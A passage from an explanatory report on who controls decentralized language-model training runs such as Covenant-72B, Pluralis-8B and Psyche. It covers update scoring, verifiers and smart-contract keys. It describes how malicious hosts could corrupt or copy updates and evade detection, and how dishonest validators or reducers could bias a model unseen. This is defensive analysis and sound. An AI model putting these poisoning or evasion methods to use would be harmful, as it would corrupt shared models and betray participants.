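| Who can remove a participant | The organizer | Pluralis, by barring an account or not renewing a credential | A newcomer can displace a low scorer when the subnet is full |
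| Who can give a participant less influence | The organizer | The software that distributes work, which favours faster machines | The validator, by not choosing its updates |
| What the participant can see | Whatever the organizer shares | Queue position, estimated wait and the machine's status | Which updates the validator chose |

Pluralis has the most direct way to remove a host. Its credentials are short-lived, and the company can exclude a host that is "no longer wanted", as Avraham and colleagues put it, by declining to renew its credential. The mechanism does not require the company to have a reason. The same power is useful against a real attacker, since honest hosts will reject the expired credential themselves.

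Some removals in Pluralis-8B were much less arbitrary. For example, a host's client shut itself down if it failed two of its last three averaging rounds, and the participant could then apply again. A fixed rule like this is easier to accept than a private decision because everyone can know it in advance and the participant can see whether it applied.

Covenant-72B has no comparable renewal step, but a validator can get much the same effect by repeatedly not selecting a participant. The participant stays registered and its machine keeps running, but its work never reaches the model. The participant can detect this because the validator announces its selections to the network.

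Getting a decision changed is harder. Pluralis offers a chat forum for technical help, but its joining instructions don't mention a way to appeal. The scoring procedure that Lidin and colleagues describe has no step for contesting a score. A mistake would usually delay a Pluralis-8B applicant. A Covenant-72B participant renting the minimum hardware would lose about $1,200 for each day that the validator wrongly left out its updates.

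## Who decides which updates enter the model

Someone has to decide which of the participants' updates to merge and how much each one counts. In Covenant-72B, the validator decided this, while Pluralis-8B relied on Pluralis's own machines.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

Covenant AI used a scoring system called Gauntlet. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the version used for an earlier model, the 1.2-billion-parameter Templar-1B. The 2026 report on Covenant-72B explains the newer version mostly in words, so the formulas below come from the 2025 paper and some details may have changed.

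The validator starts with fast checks that take little compute. An update has to arrive within a short time window and have the right format. Each participant also sends two values from every block of weights in its copy of the model, and the validator compares them with its own copy. In Templar-1B, each round moved every weight by the same amount, so the gap between the copies showed roughly how many rounds behind a participant was. A participant more than three rounds behind fails the check. Each failure multiplies part of the participant's score by 0.75, so eight in a row reduce that part to about a tenth.

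The main test measures whether an update improves the model. It uses the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts text. The validator calculates the loss on a small batch of text, applies the update at reduced strength and calculates the loss again:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here L is the loss, θ the shared weights, D the batch, Δ the update and β the reduced strength. A positive score means the update helped. The validator keeps β small because one participant's update is much noisier than an average of many, and even a good update can make the model worse if applied at full strength.

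A participant could get a good LossScore without doing any work, because everyone can download everyone else's updates and copy them. The validator therefore assigns each participant its own portion of the training text. It calculates one LossScore on assigned text and another on unassigned text. Someone who really trained on the assigned portion should usually do better there. The validator records this in a running average, μ:

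μ(new) = γ × μ(old) + (1 − γ) × s

where s is +1 if the assigned score is higher and −1 if it is lower, and γ sets how slowly μ changes. A copier should win this comparison only about half the time, so its μ stays near zero.

A participant's LossScore varies a lot between rounds even when the participant does nothing differently, and testing everyone in every round would take too long. The validator therefore ranks the participants it has tested and enters the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A participant that regularly ranks above the others gains rating points.

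The final score is the rating multiplied by μ. The validator chooses the participants with the highest scores, and their updates count equally. Templar-1B used 15 updates per round, but only five participants took the loss test each round, so at least ten updates entered the model because of their senders' past results. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a participant could send one very harmful update before its score fell.

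In Covenant-72B, the hosts also limited the damage from such an update by scaling updates relative to their median norm before averaging them. An update's norm is its overall size. Without scaling, a participant who multiplied every value by 1,000 could outweigh everyone else in the average.

### One round with four participants

Suppose that Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan are competing for three places, and that γ is 0.9. Cleo has copied Ana's update. Dan's copy of the model is four rounds out of date, so he fails a fast check. The validator tests all four and gets these results (all the numbers are invented):

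| Participant | Old μ | LossScore, unassigned text | LossScore, assigned text | New μ | Rating | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.80 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.82 | 30 | 24.6 |
| Ben | 0.70 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.73 | 26 | 19.0 |
| Cleo | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.003 | −0.01 | 29 | −0.3 |
| Dan | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.505 | 20 | 10.1 |

Ana's new μ is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 = 0.82. Dan's failed check first cuts his μ by a quarter, to 0.45, and he then gains a little because he did better on his assigned text. Cleo's rating is high because her update is as good as Ana's on unassigned text. But it does worse on her assigned text, so her μ falls below zero.

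The validator chooses Ana, Ben and Dan. It chooses Dan despite his outdated model because failing one check only lowers his score, and Cleo's score is even lower.

Now suppose the three updates have norms of 2.0, 2.2 and 11.0, and the largest is Dan's. In the simplest version of the rule, the hosts scale every update to the median norm of 2.2, so they multiply Dan's by 0.2. This reduces his share of the sum of the norms from 72% to a third. Every host then averages the three scaled updates and applies the result.

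The scores also determine pay. In Templar-1B, the validator subtracted the lowest score from every score, squared the results and paid each participant in proportion to their squared result. Ana would get 56% of the reward, Ben 34%, Dan 10% and Cleo nothing. Squaring encourages people to combine their machines into one strong participant instead of registering many weak ones.

The evidence that Gauntlet works is stronger for honest participants than for attackers. Templar-1B scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, the same as a comparison model trained by a conventional method. In a simulation with three participants, none of whom was trying to damage the model, the one that trained on twice as much text earned a higher rating, and one that had fallen three rounds behind earned a lower one. Lidin and colleagues also report that equalizing the size of updates greatly reduced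 the effect of faulty participants in practice, but they give no measurements.

### What the validator could do unseen

Covenant-72B's participants could check much of what the validator did. They all had the full model, saw the validator's list and could download the updates. They also did the averaging themselves, so the validator couldn't secretly change the result after publishing the list. A suspicious participant could calculate LossScores for everyone's updates on text it chose. It would probably notice if the validator kept choosing harmful updates, or kept rejecting someone whose updates were clearly among the best.

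Smaller abuses would be much harder to detect. A participant's score depends on which batches the validator used, which participants it tested and how the ratings developed over many rounds. A dishonest operator of the validator could test a favoured participant on text that suited that participant's update, or slightly lower a rival's score every few rounds. Because LossScores are noisy, any one of these decisions would look normal. The operator could also register its own participants and favour them.

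The choice of test text could matter even more. Participants may train on more than their assigned portion, and those whose updates do best on the validator's batches earn more and have their updates added to the model. An operator who filled the batches with a particular kind of text could slowly push the model towards it.

Others could check most of this if the validator published its batches and loss values after each round. It couldn't publish the batches beforehand, because participants would train on the data used to test them. The 2025 paper doesn't include this step, although the validator posts participants' final scores on the blockchain.

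A participant who found something wrong could do little about it. Hosts can merge a different set of updates, but their weights would then drift from the validator's copy and fail the synchronization check. Lidin and colleagues intended this pressure to stay synchronized, because they found it very hard to compare participants whose models had diverged. But a participant who refuses to follow the validator loses score and pay, even if the validator is wrong.

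Bittensor combines scores from several validators to set participants' rewards, so no single validator fully controls them. In Templar-1B, however, the validator with the largest stake (tokens it had put at risk as a guarantee of good behaviour) decided which updates entered the model. It alone supplied the list of chosen participants, and it also supplied the checkpoints that newcomers downloaded. Lidin and colleagues describe this as a simplification that later versions could remove. Their explanation of how updates were chosen for Covenant-72B still refers to "the validator" in the singular, which suggests the same arrangement but doesn't prove it.

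### Averaging in Pluralis-8B

Averaging is a good example of why Avraham and colleagues concede that Pluralis-8B was not decentralized. Contributors could join only the middle stages, and each held four of the model's 32 main layers, so they couldn't run a test like LossScore, which requires running the whole model.

One middle stage had four Pluralis machines and 12 contributors. In each averaging round, all 16 sent their values, but only the four Pluralis machines were reducers, the nodes that compute the average. Each reducer averaged a quarter of the values, giving more weight to hosts that had processed more text since the last round, then sent every host a correction.

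Suppose three hosts have done equal work and have values of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.62 for the same weight. The average is 0.56. The reducer sends each host the difference between the average and the host's own value, so the first host should receive +0.06. To make the weight 0.59, a dishonest reducer would send that host +0.09 instead.

The first host knows only its own value and the reply. If the reply is correct, the other two values must add up to 3 × 0.59 − 0.50 = 1.27, as 0.61 and 0.66 would. The host can't rule this out, because for any reply there is some pair of values that would make it correct.

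Comparing replies doesn't help either if they all lead to the same false average. If the reducer sends the hosts +0.09, +0.03 and −0.03, all three end up at 0.59 instead of the correct 0.56. The hosts could detect this only by telling each other the values they had sent (0.50, 0.56 and 0.62) and checking the average. In Pluralis-8B, hosts sent these values only to the reducers. A very large error would probably stand out because the copies normally stay close together, but a small push in the same direction every round might not.

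A dishonest reducer could also leave out a particular host on purpose, and the omission would look much like one caused by a bad connection. Reducers normally drop any sender that takes too long, and in the stage with 16 hosts, some rounds went ahead with only 15 hosts' values.

### Reliability as a reason for central averaging

Pluralis did the averaging itself in case home computers dropped out partway through, and the records from the run support this concern. In the first stage, when Pluralis owned every machine, almost all transfers succeeded. In the middle stages, hosts often missed the reply from at least one reducer, and averaging took up to eight times longer after contributors joined.

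Pluralis's tests suggest the system could cope with some unreliable reducers. When the team shut down four of them in one stage, the disruption was temporary and later rounds were complete. In experiments with a smaller model, training got worse only when participation in the averaging fell below about 85%. Home computers would fail far more often than the reducers did in a single planned test, so these results don't show that home computers could serve as reducers.

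Reliability also doesn't explain why nobody else checked the average. A checker can disappear without doing any harm, so an ordinary home computer would be good enough. Each contributor sent about 1,450 megabits per averaging round, and rounds took place roughly every 17 minutes. Over a 200-megabit-per-second connection, a contributor could send a second copy to an independent checker in about seven seconds, and the checker could receive values from all 16 hosts in about two minutes. The reducers would have to publish which hosts they had included, and the checker would have to allow for small rounding differences, but neither seems especially difficult.

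### Letting participants check each other

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov et al., 2021) proposes a way to divide both the averaging and the checking among participants. It builds on butterfly all-reduce, a method in which each host averages one slice of the update. After each step, the hosts jointly generate random numbers that determine which of them will be checkers and which host each checker will examine. No single organizer chooses the checkers, and a cheating host can't know in advance whether another host will check its work.

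A few checks per step can be enough to catch a dishonest host. Suppose seven of 16 hosts are dishonest and never report each other, and the draw assigns two checks per step. A given dishonest host has a 2 in 16 chance of being checked and a 9 in 15 chance that its checker is honest, so each time it cheats, it has a 7.5% chance of being caught. If it cheats at every step, it has about a 96% chance of being caught within 40 steps. The design also limits how much damage it can do before then.

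The proportion in this example is realistic for research on the subject. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) compares the shares of malicious participants that different studies assume, and lists 43.75%, or seven in 16, for Gorbunov and colleagues' work.

The extra communication grows with the square of the number of hosts but stays small. For 70 hosts, the square is 4,900, while an uncompressed Covenant-72B update has about 72 billion values.

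Some runs can't meet the method's requirements. Every host needs access to all the training data and must be able to contact every other host. The method also uses data parallelism, so each host must hold the whole model, which rules out most of the machines in Pluralis-8B. A checker presumably has to repeat some of the other host's work, so rounding differences between GPUs would be a problem here too.

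Participants in such a run no longer need to trust one reducer, but they still have to trust that most hosts are honest. An organizer who controlled admission could add enough of its own machines to outnumber everyone else. Participants also rely on the client software to carry out the draw and the checks correctly.

### Verifiers between the stages

In pipeline parallelism, a malicious host can corrupt the intermediate results it passes forward or the corrections it passes back. Hosts in later stages then work with bad data and may appear malicious themselves. SENTINEL, by Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis, puts trusted nodes called verifiers between the stages, and all messages pass through them.

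Each verifier keeps running averages of the messages from a stage. It measures how far every new message is from the average in four different ways. For each measure, it compares the distance d with recent distances and flags the sender if

|d − median| ≥ k × (Q₃ − Q₁)

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the values below which a quarter and three-quarters of the recent distances fall. The usual value of k is 1.5, but the verifier adjusts it to keep false alarms rare. In the experiments, it banned a host after five violations, or immediately for an extreme one. A host could work off a violation with 100 clean steps.

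The main experiments trained a model with 600 million parameters on 128 hosts, and a quarter of the hosts in each stage were malicious. Training without an attack ended with a loss of about 3.82. Many attacks on the intermediate results pushed the loss above 7 without protection, but with SENTINEL it never exceeded 3.85.

SENTINEL did much worse against some attacks on the corrections, catching none of the hosts that reversed them or randomly flipped some of their signs. The final loss in those tests was between 3.89 and 3.99, about the same as without protection. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks it misses do limited damage, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, the possible harm shrinks with the detection threshold. The loss results fit that argument, but a backdoor need not raise the loss much, and the researchers leave backdoors outside the scope of their defence.

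It also flagged honest hosts. When attackers used a mixture of methods, between 8% and 18% of the hosts it flagged were honest. In one test with a larger model, where attackers sent outdated results, only 37.5% of the flagged hosts were malicious. The final loss was still close to normal, so an organizer looking only at the model might not notice how many honest hosts had been removed.

SENTINEL requires malicious hosts to make up less than half of every stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues calculate how many the whole system can contain if it assigns hosts to stages at random. With p stages, d hosts per stage and an accepted risk of ε, their guarantee holds for up to

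b = dp/2 − p × √((d/2) × ln(p/ε))

malicious hosts. For 16 stages with 100 hosts each and a 1% risk, b is 492 out of 1,600, or about 31%. With only eight hosts per stage, as in the main experiments, the result is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing. The formula is cautious and a small network might still be safe, but a run the size of Pluralis-8B couldn't rely on it for much protection.

SENTINEL depends heavily on the organizer. It assumes that the hosts of the first and last stages are honest, that there are no attackers during an initial period (1,000 steps in the main experiments), and, most importantly, that the verifiers are honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest having the trainers, the nodes that pass data between stages, also act as verifiers, because the organizer already controls the trainers. They leave dishonest averaging to other defences. Pluralis could therefore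 have used SENTINEL throughout its run without giving participants any way to check the reducers.

### The power that comes with a defence

Someone must be able to reject updates to keep bad ones out of the model, but whoever has that power can also reject updates from honest participants. A defence can therefore protect the model from participants while making them more dependent on whoever runs the defence.

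SENTINEL is a particularly clear example. When a verifier suspects a host of tampering, it stops passing on the real corrections for that batch and sends the affected hosts its stored average instead. It does this in a way the hosts can't notice. There is a good reason for the secrecy, since an attacker who knew exactly when it had been detected could learn to avoid detection. But a dishonest operator could use the same feature to send honest hosts whatever corrections it liked. (A later section looks at how much harm an organizer could do to a model.)

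Running without any defence would be worse in an open network. In the experiments with SENTINEL, a minority of hosts could ruin an unprotected model, while an organizer usually has good reason to want its own model to work. Participants are also free to leave. These are fair reasons to doubt that organizers will routinely sabotage their runs, but they are less convincing if a hacker has taken over the organizer's machines or if the organizer wants to add something that participants wouldn't notice.

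Repeating every calculation on a second host, much as BOINC does, would make the results easier to check. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that this would catch every attack in their comparison but halve the speed, from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens per second.

A cheaper option might be to let several organizations run verifiers. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that a trainer that also acts as a verifier costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a host that does the training. A university or a group of participants could probably afford a few. These verifiers would have to receive the same messages as the organizer's verifiers, which would add traffic, and they would need some way to prove their identity. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave the problem of volunteer verifiers to future work.

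## What a smart contract can and cannot take over from the organizer

Pluralis ran the Authorizer and the reducers itself, so participants had to trust the company about what those programs did. Nous Research instead put Psyche's coordinator in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that applies its rules automatically to whoever calls it. The contract can move a run from one round to the next without a company server controlling it. But it can't train the model, and it relies on reports for all its information about the hosts, so people outside the contract still make many of the decisions.

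### Why the training stays off the chain

People can trust a blockchain's results because many computers repeat each calculation and compare answers. Repeating a training run this way would take an impractical amount of computation. Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, so a chain of 1,000 computers would need about 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 used roughly that many, but this run would only produce a model about as good as one from 2023.

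The computers would also have to get exactly the same answer, which rounding makes as difficult here as in BOINC. Nous Research notes that even two identical accelerators may give slightly different results, and that adding three numbers in a different order can change the total. Suppose a processor keeps only three significant digits. Adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because rounding removes each small number in turn, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01.

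A smart contract can run a small model. *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation* (2025) describes how to translate machine learning models into smart contracts so that financial platforms can jointly train a model to detect attacks. The contracts run on rollups, which are cheaper networks that process transactions outside the main blockchain and post the results to it. The on-chain and off-chain versions of the model have to match bit for bit. A language model with billions of weights would be far too large for this method.

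Networks that train large models put only a small record on the chain. At two bytes per weight, a copy of Covenant-72B takes 144 gigabytes, while a common type of hash (a digital fingerprint) takes 32 bytes. Hosts can check downloaded weights against a hash in the contract, but the hash doesn't show how the weights were produced.

Contracts can also count votes. *Cortex-FL* (2026) describes a system for federated learning, in which several organizations train one model without sharing their raw data. Some nodes propose updates, and others merge the proposals, test the result on their own data and vote on it. Each voter commits to a hidden vote and reveals it later, so that nobody can copy another voter. The contract then selects the checkpoint for the next round.

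A vote like this replaces a decision that the validator made in Covenant-72B. But the weights pass through S3, Amazon's online storage service. The contract also can't verify whether a voter ran the test, because the test data never leaves the voter's machine.

### One epoch in Psyche

Psyche divides a training run into epochs (of 500 steps, for example), and hosts normally join or leave between epochs. The smart contract stores the list of participants and the current phase of the run. It first waits for a minimum number of hosts to connect, then gives them time to download and load the model. If too many disconnect during this warmup, the contract goes back to waiting for hosts.

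When training starts, the contract supplies a random seed that determines which host trains on which data. Suppose five hosts, numbered 0 to 4, share five batches of text, and host i takes batch

(i + seed) mod 5

where "mod 5" means the remainder after dividing by 5. If the seed is 3, host 0 takes batch 3, host 1 takes batch 4 and host 2 takes batch 0. Psyche's real rule is probably more complicated, but the principle is the same. Every host can work out the whole assignment for itself, so nobody has to hand out the work and nobody can quietly give a favoured participant an easier batch.

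The contract's random numbers also determine which hosts serve as witnesses. Nous Research's description doesn't explain where these numbers come from, and anyone who could influence them might be able to choose the witnesses.

Each host announces its update to the others with a hash, and the hosts download the updates from one another. An optional setting reduces every value in the compressed update to its sign, plus or minus. Nous Research introduced this to save bandwidth, but it should also stop participants from outweighing everyone else by sending huge values. Covenant AI prevented this by scaling the updates.

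The hosts produce an update in step 0. In step 1, while the hosts train on the next batch, the witnesses report which updates arrived. The hosts apply the update in step 2. This overlap keeps fast machines from sitting idle while slow connections catch up.

A witness keeps its report short by sending a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. Each update that arrives sets a few of the bits to 1, and a calculation on the update determines which ones. Suppose update A sets bits 2 and 7, and update B sets bits 4 and 7. If update C would set bits 3 and 4, it clearly didn't arrive, because bit 3 is still 0. But if update D would set bits 2 and 4, the filter wrongly indicates that D arrived. For n updates, m bits and k bits per update, the chance of this mistake is about

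(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

If a witness reports 100 updates in a 1,000-bit Bloom filter, with seven bits set per update, the chance that the filter wrongly matches an update that isn't in the report is about 0.8%. The report takes up 125 bytes, compared with 3,200 for a list of 100 full hashes. The smaller size is useful when every witness has to send its report to a blockchain.

Hosts also report failures to the contract. If a client doesn't receive data from another host, it sends the contract a health check. After enough negative reports, the contract removes that host, and others train on its share of the data. A large enough group of dishonest participants could presumably remove an honest host in the same way.

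An epoch ends when the hosts have finished its steps, or earlier if too few hosts remain or too few witnesses report. The contract then starts a cooldown, in which certain hosts upload the weights to Hugging Face and send the web address to the contract. Newcomers can download the model from there or request its layers from hosts already in the run.

A web address is weaker protection than a hash, because whoever controls the account may be able to replace the file. Nous Research doesn't mention recording a hash at this step, although the contract could easily store one.

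### Updates that arrive but do harm

Witness reports record only whether updates arrived, not their quality. A participant who sent random signs on time would get the same report as one who sent an honest update.

Nous Research plans to catch this with replication, as BOINC does, but it needs a way to measure how similar two results are. One candidate is the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If one host's update changes positions 2, 5, 8 and 9 and another's changes 2, 5, 8 and 11, they share three of the five positions, so the index is 0.6. Another measure adds up the differences between values, and a third counts the positions where the values differ. An attacker might fool any one of these, so Nous Research wants to combine them.

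The company has not yet settled how much difference to allow, and it says the harm attackers could do within that tolerance still needs study. It calls a practical version of the check "still an open problem". LambdaClass, which helps develop Psyche, also describes these measures as still under exploration in *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*.

Spheron's *Decentralized LLM Training* claims that Psyche already scores each node's contributions and pays rewards for them. Spheron sells computing power, and Nous Research's own description of Psyche includes no such scoring, so the claim is probably wrong or premature.

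Without scoring, no validator can favour some participants over others, as one could in Covenant-72B. But the network has little protection against bad updates beyond choosing who can participate, which is a good reason for the whitelist.

The contract doesn't check the training text. It can assign a batch to a host by number, but a data provider supplies the text. Each host may keep its own copy of the data or fetch it from a server. If all the hosts use the same server, its operator can change the text without changing the contract, unless the hosts have hashes of the original data to compare.

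### Who holds each decision

The contract controls the timing of a run quite thoroughly. The table lists who controls the rest. It marks several powers "not established" because Nous Research's descriptions don't identify who holds them.

| Decision | Part the contract plays | Who holds the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a run | Stores the run's details | Nous Research announced the known runs; whether others can create one is not established |
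| Configuring a run | Applies the settings | Nous Research chose Consilience's data and design; who can change settings during a run is not established |
| Pausing a run | Pauses automatically if hosts or witness reports are lacking | Whether anyone can also pause it by hand is not established |
| Ending a run | Ends each epoch by rule | Nous Research announced the move from Consilience to new runs; who can end a run in the contract is not established |
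| Approving participants | Stores the list of participants | Nous Research, at least on the test network; the holder of the admission key is not established |
| Replacing the contract's code | None that limits the key holder, as far as is known | Not established |
| Maintaining the client repository | None | An account called PsycheFoundation; the people who can approve a release are not established |
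| Hosting data | Supplies the seed for choosing batches | Each host for its own copy, or the operator of a data server |
| Uploading weights | Stores the web address | Certain hosts; who controls the Hugging Face account is not established |

Admission is the clearest example of a decision that stayed with the organizer. Nous Research said in *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* that it would screen the providers of computing power centrally at first and move to open entry "over time". Interested people had to contact the company. Spheron adds that each node identifies itself with a Solana wallet and must meet the run's authorization requirements. In such a system, the contract can reject every unauthorized host, but whoever holds the key that grants authorization decides who gets in.

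Nous Research also kept control of the larger plan for Consilience. It chose the training text, about 14 trillion tokens of which came from one collection of web pages, and decided to release versions with and without a final phase of training that usually improves test scores. It planned to train on 20 trillion tokens, but Lidin and colleagues put the run's actual total at 1.2 trillion, or 6% of the plan.

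Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* announced a move "from provability to performance" and plans to train several new models, including one based on a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance. It describes the runs as coordinated by smart contracts "with no human intermediary". That may be true of the steps within a run, but people at Nous Research clearly decided which models the network would train next.

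The client repository has moved at least partly out of the company's name. A copy of its front page, published under the name Psyche Foundation, shows that the project is now called nousnet. This is weak evidence about who controls the client, since the same people could run both the foundation and the company. Whoever can approve a release has considerable power over participants, because the client, unlike the contract, runs on their machines.

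The missing entry for the contract's code matters most, because whoever can replace that code can in principle change every rule in the table's middle column. On Solana, the key that allows this is called the upgrade authority. The Solana Glossary's *Programming Model* defines an authority as a public key with administrative privileges over a resource. Anyone who has the program's address can look up its upgrade authority, but can't tell from the key alone who owns it.

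### INTELLECT-2 and Gensyn

Prime Intellect used a blockchain for much less in INTELLECT-2, a run in which participants' machines generated attempts at problems to train a 32-billion-parameter model. The ledger stored information about the run, who owned it and what each participant had contributed (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). Most of the other coordinating software ran on one cluster of servers.

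A new host checked its own hardware, sent its details to a directory on those servers and registered on the ledger. It then had to wait for a program called the orchestrator, which looked for new hosts and sent each one a signed invitation. The ledger checked the invitation before making the host an active contributor. It could reject a forged invitation but couldn't make the orchestrator send a real one. Jaghouar and colleagues call the contributors "permissionless", although a host couldn't contribute without an invitation.

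Prime Intellect also kept the training itself on trusted machines. These machines calculated the new weights and sent them out through trusted relay servers, with a hash so that hosts could detect a damaged copy. A trusted validator checked the participants' attempts. Letting hosts pass the weights to each other would have revealed their internet addresses to strangers who might attack them. Psyche's direct connections, which avoid central relays about 90% of the time, presumably carry the same risk.

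Some of the fairness that Psyche gets from its contract doesn't require a blockchain at all. INTELLECT-2 chose each host's problems with a seed that anyone could calculate:

seed = node address × step + number of submissions for this step

If a host had the address 7 (real addresses are far longer) and had already submitted two attempts in step 10, its seed would be 7 × 10 + 2 = 72. The validator repeated the calculation to check that the host hadn't picked easy problems.

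*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of centralization. In one, the model is synchronized through a single server. In the other, an organization assigns the work and monitors the machines. INTELLECT-2 had something close to both, while Psyche largely removes the central server and automates much of the assignment and monitoring. The paper concludes that no training protocol was fully decentralized in mid-2025.

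The role of Prime Intellect's contracts in late 2026 is less clear. An undated copy of the Prime Network code's front page describes contracts based on Ethereum, another blockchain, that manage the "economic layer", and says users can run the protocol only locally for now. *Prime Intellect's case for decentralized AI*, on a personal website, describes a test version on Base, a network built on top of Ethereum. Both descriptions fit the 2025 design, in which the chain was mainly for accounts and rewards, but neither is strong evidence of how the system works today.

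Gensyn, a company that also set out to build a network for machine learning, now lists its test-network products in an archive of "paused" projects. One of its current tools makes a model produce the same output on different supported hardware and issues a receipt that others can check. The tool works for using a model but not for training one. A later section covers Verde, Gensyn's procedure for settling disputes about training. It is not established who holds the keys to Gensyn's contracts.

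### Public rules and the people behind them

On-chain coordination has advantages over a private server. Participants can read the rules before they join, and anyone who knows how to read the chain can check whether the contract followed them. A change to a contract's settings also leaves a dated public record, whereas Pluralis could change the Authorizer's requirements during a run and an applicant might find out only by being refused.

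In a dispute, a participant who has been removed from the run can use that record to show when the removal happened and which reports led to it. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) is about AI agents, not training, but it identifies this kind of shared evidence as the main value of blockchains. It leaves dispute arbitration and regulation to institutions outside the chain.

Nobody can stop the contract by seizing one server. Pluralis-8B depended on Pluralis's own machines, but in Psyche every host appears to hold the whole model, so the remaining hosts might be able to continue if Nous Research went bankrupt. They would need access to the data, and might need someone to approve newcomers. If Hugging Face closed the account with the checkpoints, hosts could still get the weights from each other. This is a substantial advantage for people who worry about censorship, though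 nobody seems to have tested it by switching off everything Nous Research runs.

A smart contract enforces rules using information that others supply. It can perfectly enforce a rule that only listed hosts may join, even if the organizer writes the list. It can assign training batches at random, even if someone else chooses the text in them. It can also send every newcomer to the same web address, regardless of which model weights are stored there.

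The holder of the upgrade key may be able to change the contract's rules as well. Someone who stole the key could install a version that gives new hosts the address of a tampered model. Hosts already in the run would still have the real weights, but those that join at the next epoch may download the tampered ones. The chain would record the replacement, so participants could discover it, but most probably don't watch for such changes, and the record wouldn't undo the damage.

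A public contract can make a run look safer than it is. To check the contract, someone has to read the published source code, compile it, and confirm that the result matches the program on the chain. Few owners of gaming cards will do that, so most would rely on a small number of experts.

### Delays, shared keys and frozen code

Organizers can limit the upgrade key in several ways. One is a time delay, where the contract applies a change only, say, two days after the key holder announces it. This suits Psyche because hosts can leave between epochs with little loss. If the delay is longer than an epoch, a participant who dislikes the change can finish the current work and leave before it takes effect.

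A delay also slows urgent repairs, so the lending platform Gearbox has an Emergency Admin who can act immediately. A training network would probably want something similar, but the powers should be narrow, because someone who can only pause a run can do much less harm than someone who can replace its code without warning.

Another remedy is to require several signatures. CrunchDAO, which has its own machine-learning network on Solana, strongly recommends this for coordinators' wallets on the main network. Suppose five people hold keys, any three can approve a change, and a thief has an independent 5% chance of stealing each key. The chance of stealing at least three is

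10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. The calculation no longer holds if all five people keep their keys on the same company's computers. And if all five work for the organizer, the arrangement does little against a dishonest organizer. Giving some of the keys to participants or to a university would help more, although they might be slow to respond when something breaks.

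The organizer can also give up the upgrade key, so that nobody can replace the contract's code. Any mistake then stays in the contract, which is a serious drawback for a young network. When Nous Research announced Psyche, it described the network's core functions as still in active development, and it later rebuilt part of the code to support new kinds of training. An administrator also keeps any powers the frozen code grants, such as editing the list of participants or pausing the run.

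An organizer that no longer holds any keys to the contract could still deploy a second one and release a client that connects to it. Participants who install updates automatically would move to the new contract without deciding to. Others could stay with the old client, which is more choice than Pluralis offered. They would need enough hosts to continue and someone to maintain the software.

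## Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor as a test of who was in control

Bittensor openly documents who can replace its blockchain's code, whereas it is not established who can replace the code of Psyche's contract. In April 2026 Covenant AI, which had trained Covenant-72B on Bittensor, left the network and accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling it. Covenant AI organized the run but depended on a blockchain that others controlled, much as the run's participants depended on Covenant AI.

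### From the blocks to the rewards

A blockchain stores transactions in batches called blocks, and whoever produces the blocks can leave out a transaction, such as a participant's registration. A February roadmap from Bittensor (2026) describes a proof-of-authority system, in which only approved machines produce blocks. The Opentensor Foundation, which built the network, directly controls this system, according to the roadmap. Bittensor plans to let token holders elect the block producers instead. This change doesn't seem to have happened yet, since it isn't in Bittensor's *Releases*, a list of upgrades that runs to October 2026.

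Three people, known as the Triumvirate, can change the chain's rules. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, they hold the keys to sudo, an administrator function that can replace the chain's code. Any two of them can approve an operation, and the foundation appointed all three. Under Bittensor's earlier rules, proposals also needed majority approval from a senate of the network's leading validators. Bittensor has since removed the senate, and by mid-2026 there was no on-chain voting.

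Bittensor's *Release process* explains that when developers merge a change into the code repository, an automatic system builds the new version, tries it on two test networks and proposes it to the main network. Rao Foundation's *Runtime 448 (proposed)*, a release notice for an August upgrade, adds that this system gives one of two required approvals and the Triumvirate gives the other. Anyone can rebuild the program from the published code and compare it with the proposed version. That would reveal a hidden change, but it doesn't give outsiders a vote on the upgrade.

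Each subnet also has an owner, who controls its settings and receives a share of its rewards. Covenant AI owned subnet 3, then called Templar, and two others. It also wrote the training software and the Gauntlet scoring rules that validators used there.

The chain regularly creates new tokens, called emissions, and divides them among the subnets. Each subnet also has its own token, which people buy and sell for TAO. Bittensor changed the rule for dividing emissions in December 2025 and again in July 2026, when it adopted one based on price. At the time of the dispute, a subnet's share depended on its net inflow, meaning the TAO that flowed in minus the TAO that flowed out. If two subnets each had a net inflow of 100 TAO, and emissions were simply proportional to net inflow (the real formula was more complicated), each would get half. If one investor then took 60 TAO out of the first, its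 share would fall to 40/140, or about 29%.

An investor with a large holding can do this without a special key. Gaspar (2026), in *State of Bittensor*, counted 128 subnets and estimated that they held about 20% of the TAO in circulation, an average of 0.16% each. A few large sales could therefore significantly affect one subnet.

Validators can also cut participants' pay by submitting scores that make the chain burn (destroy) a subnet's emissions instead of paying them out. They have used this power against owners they thought were cheating.

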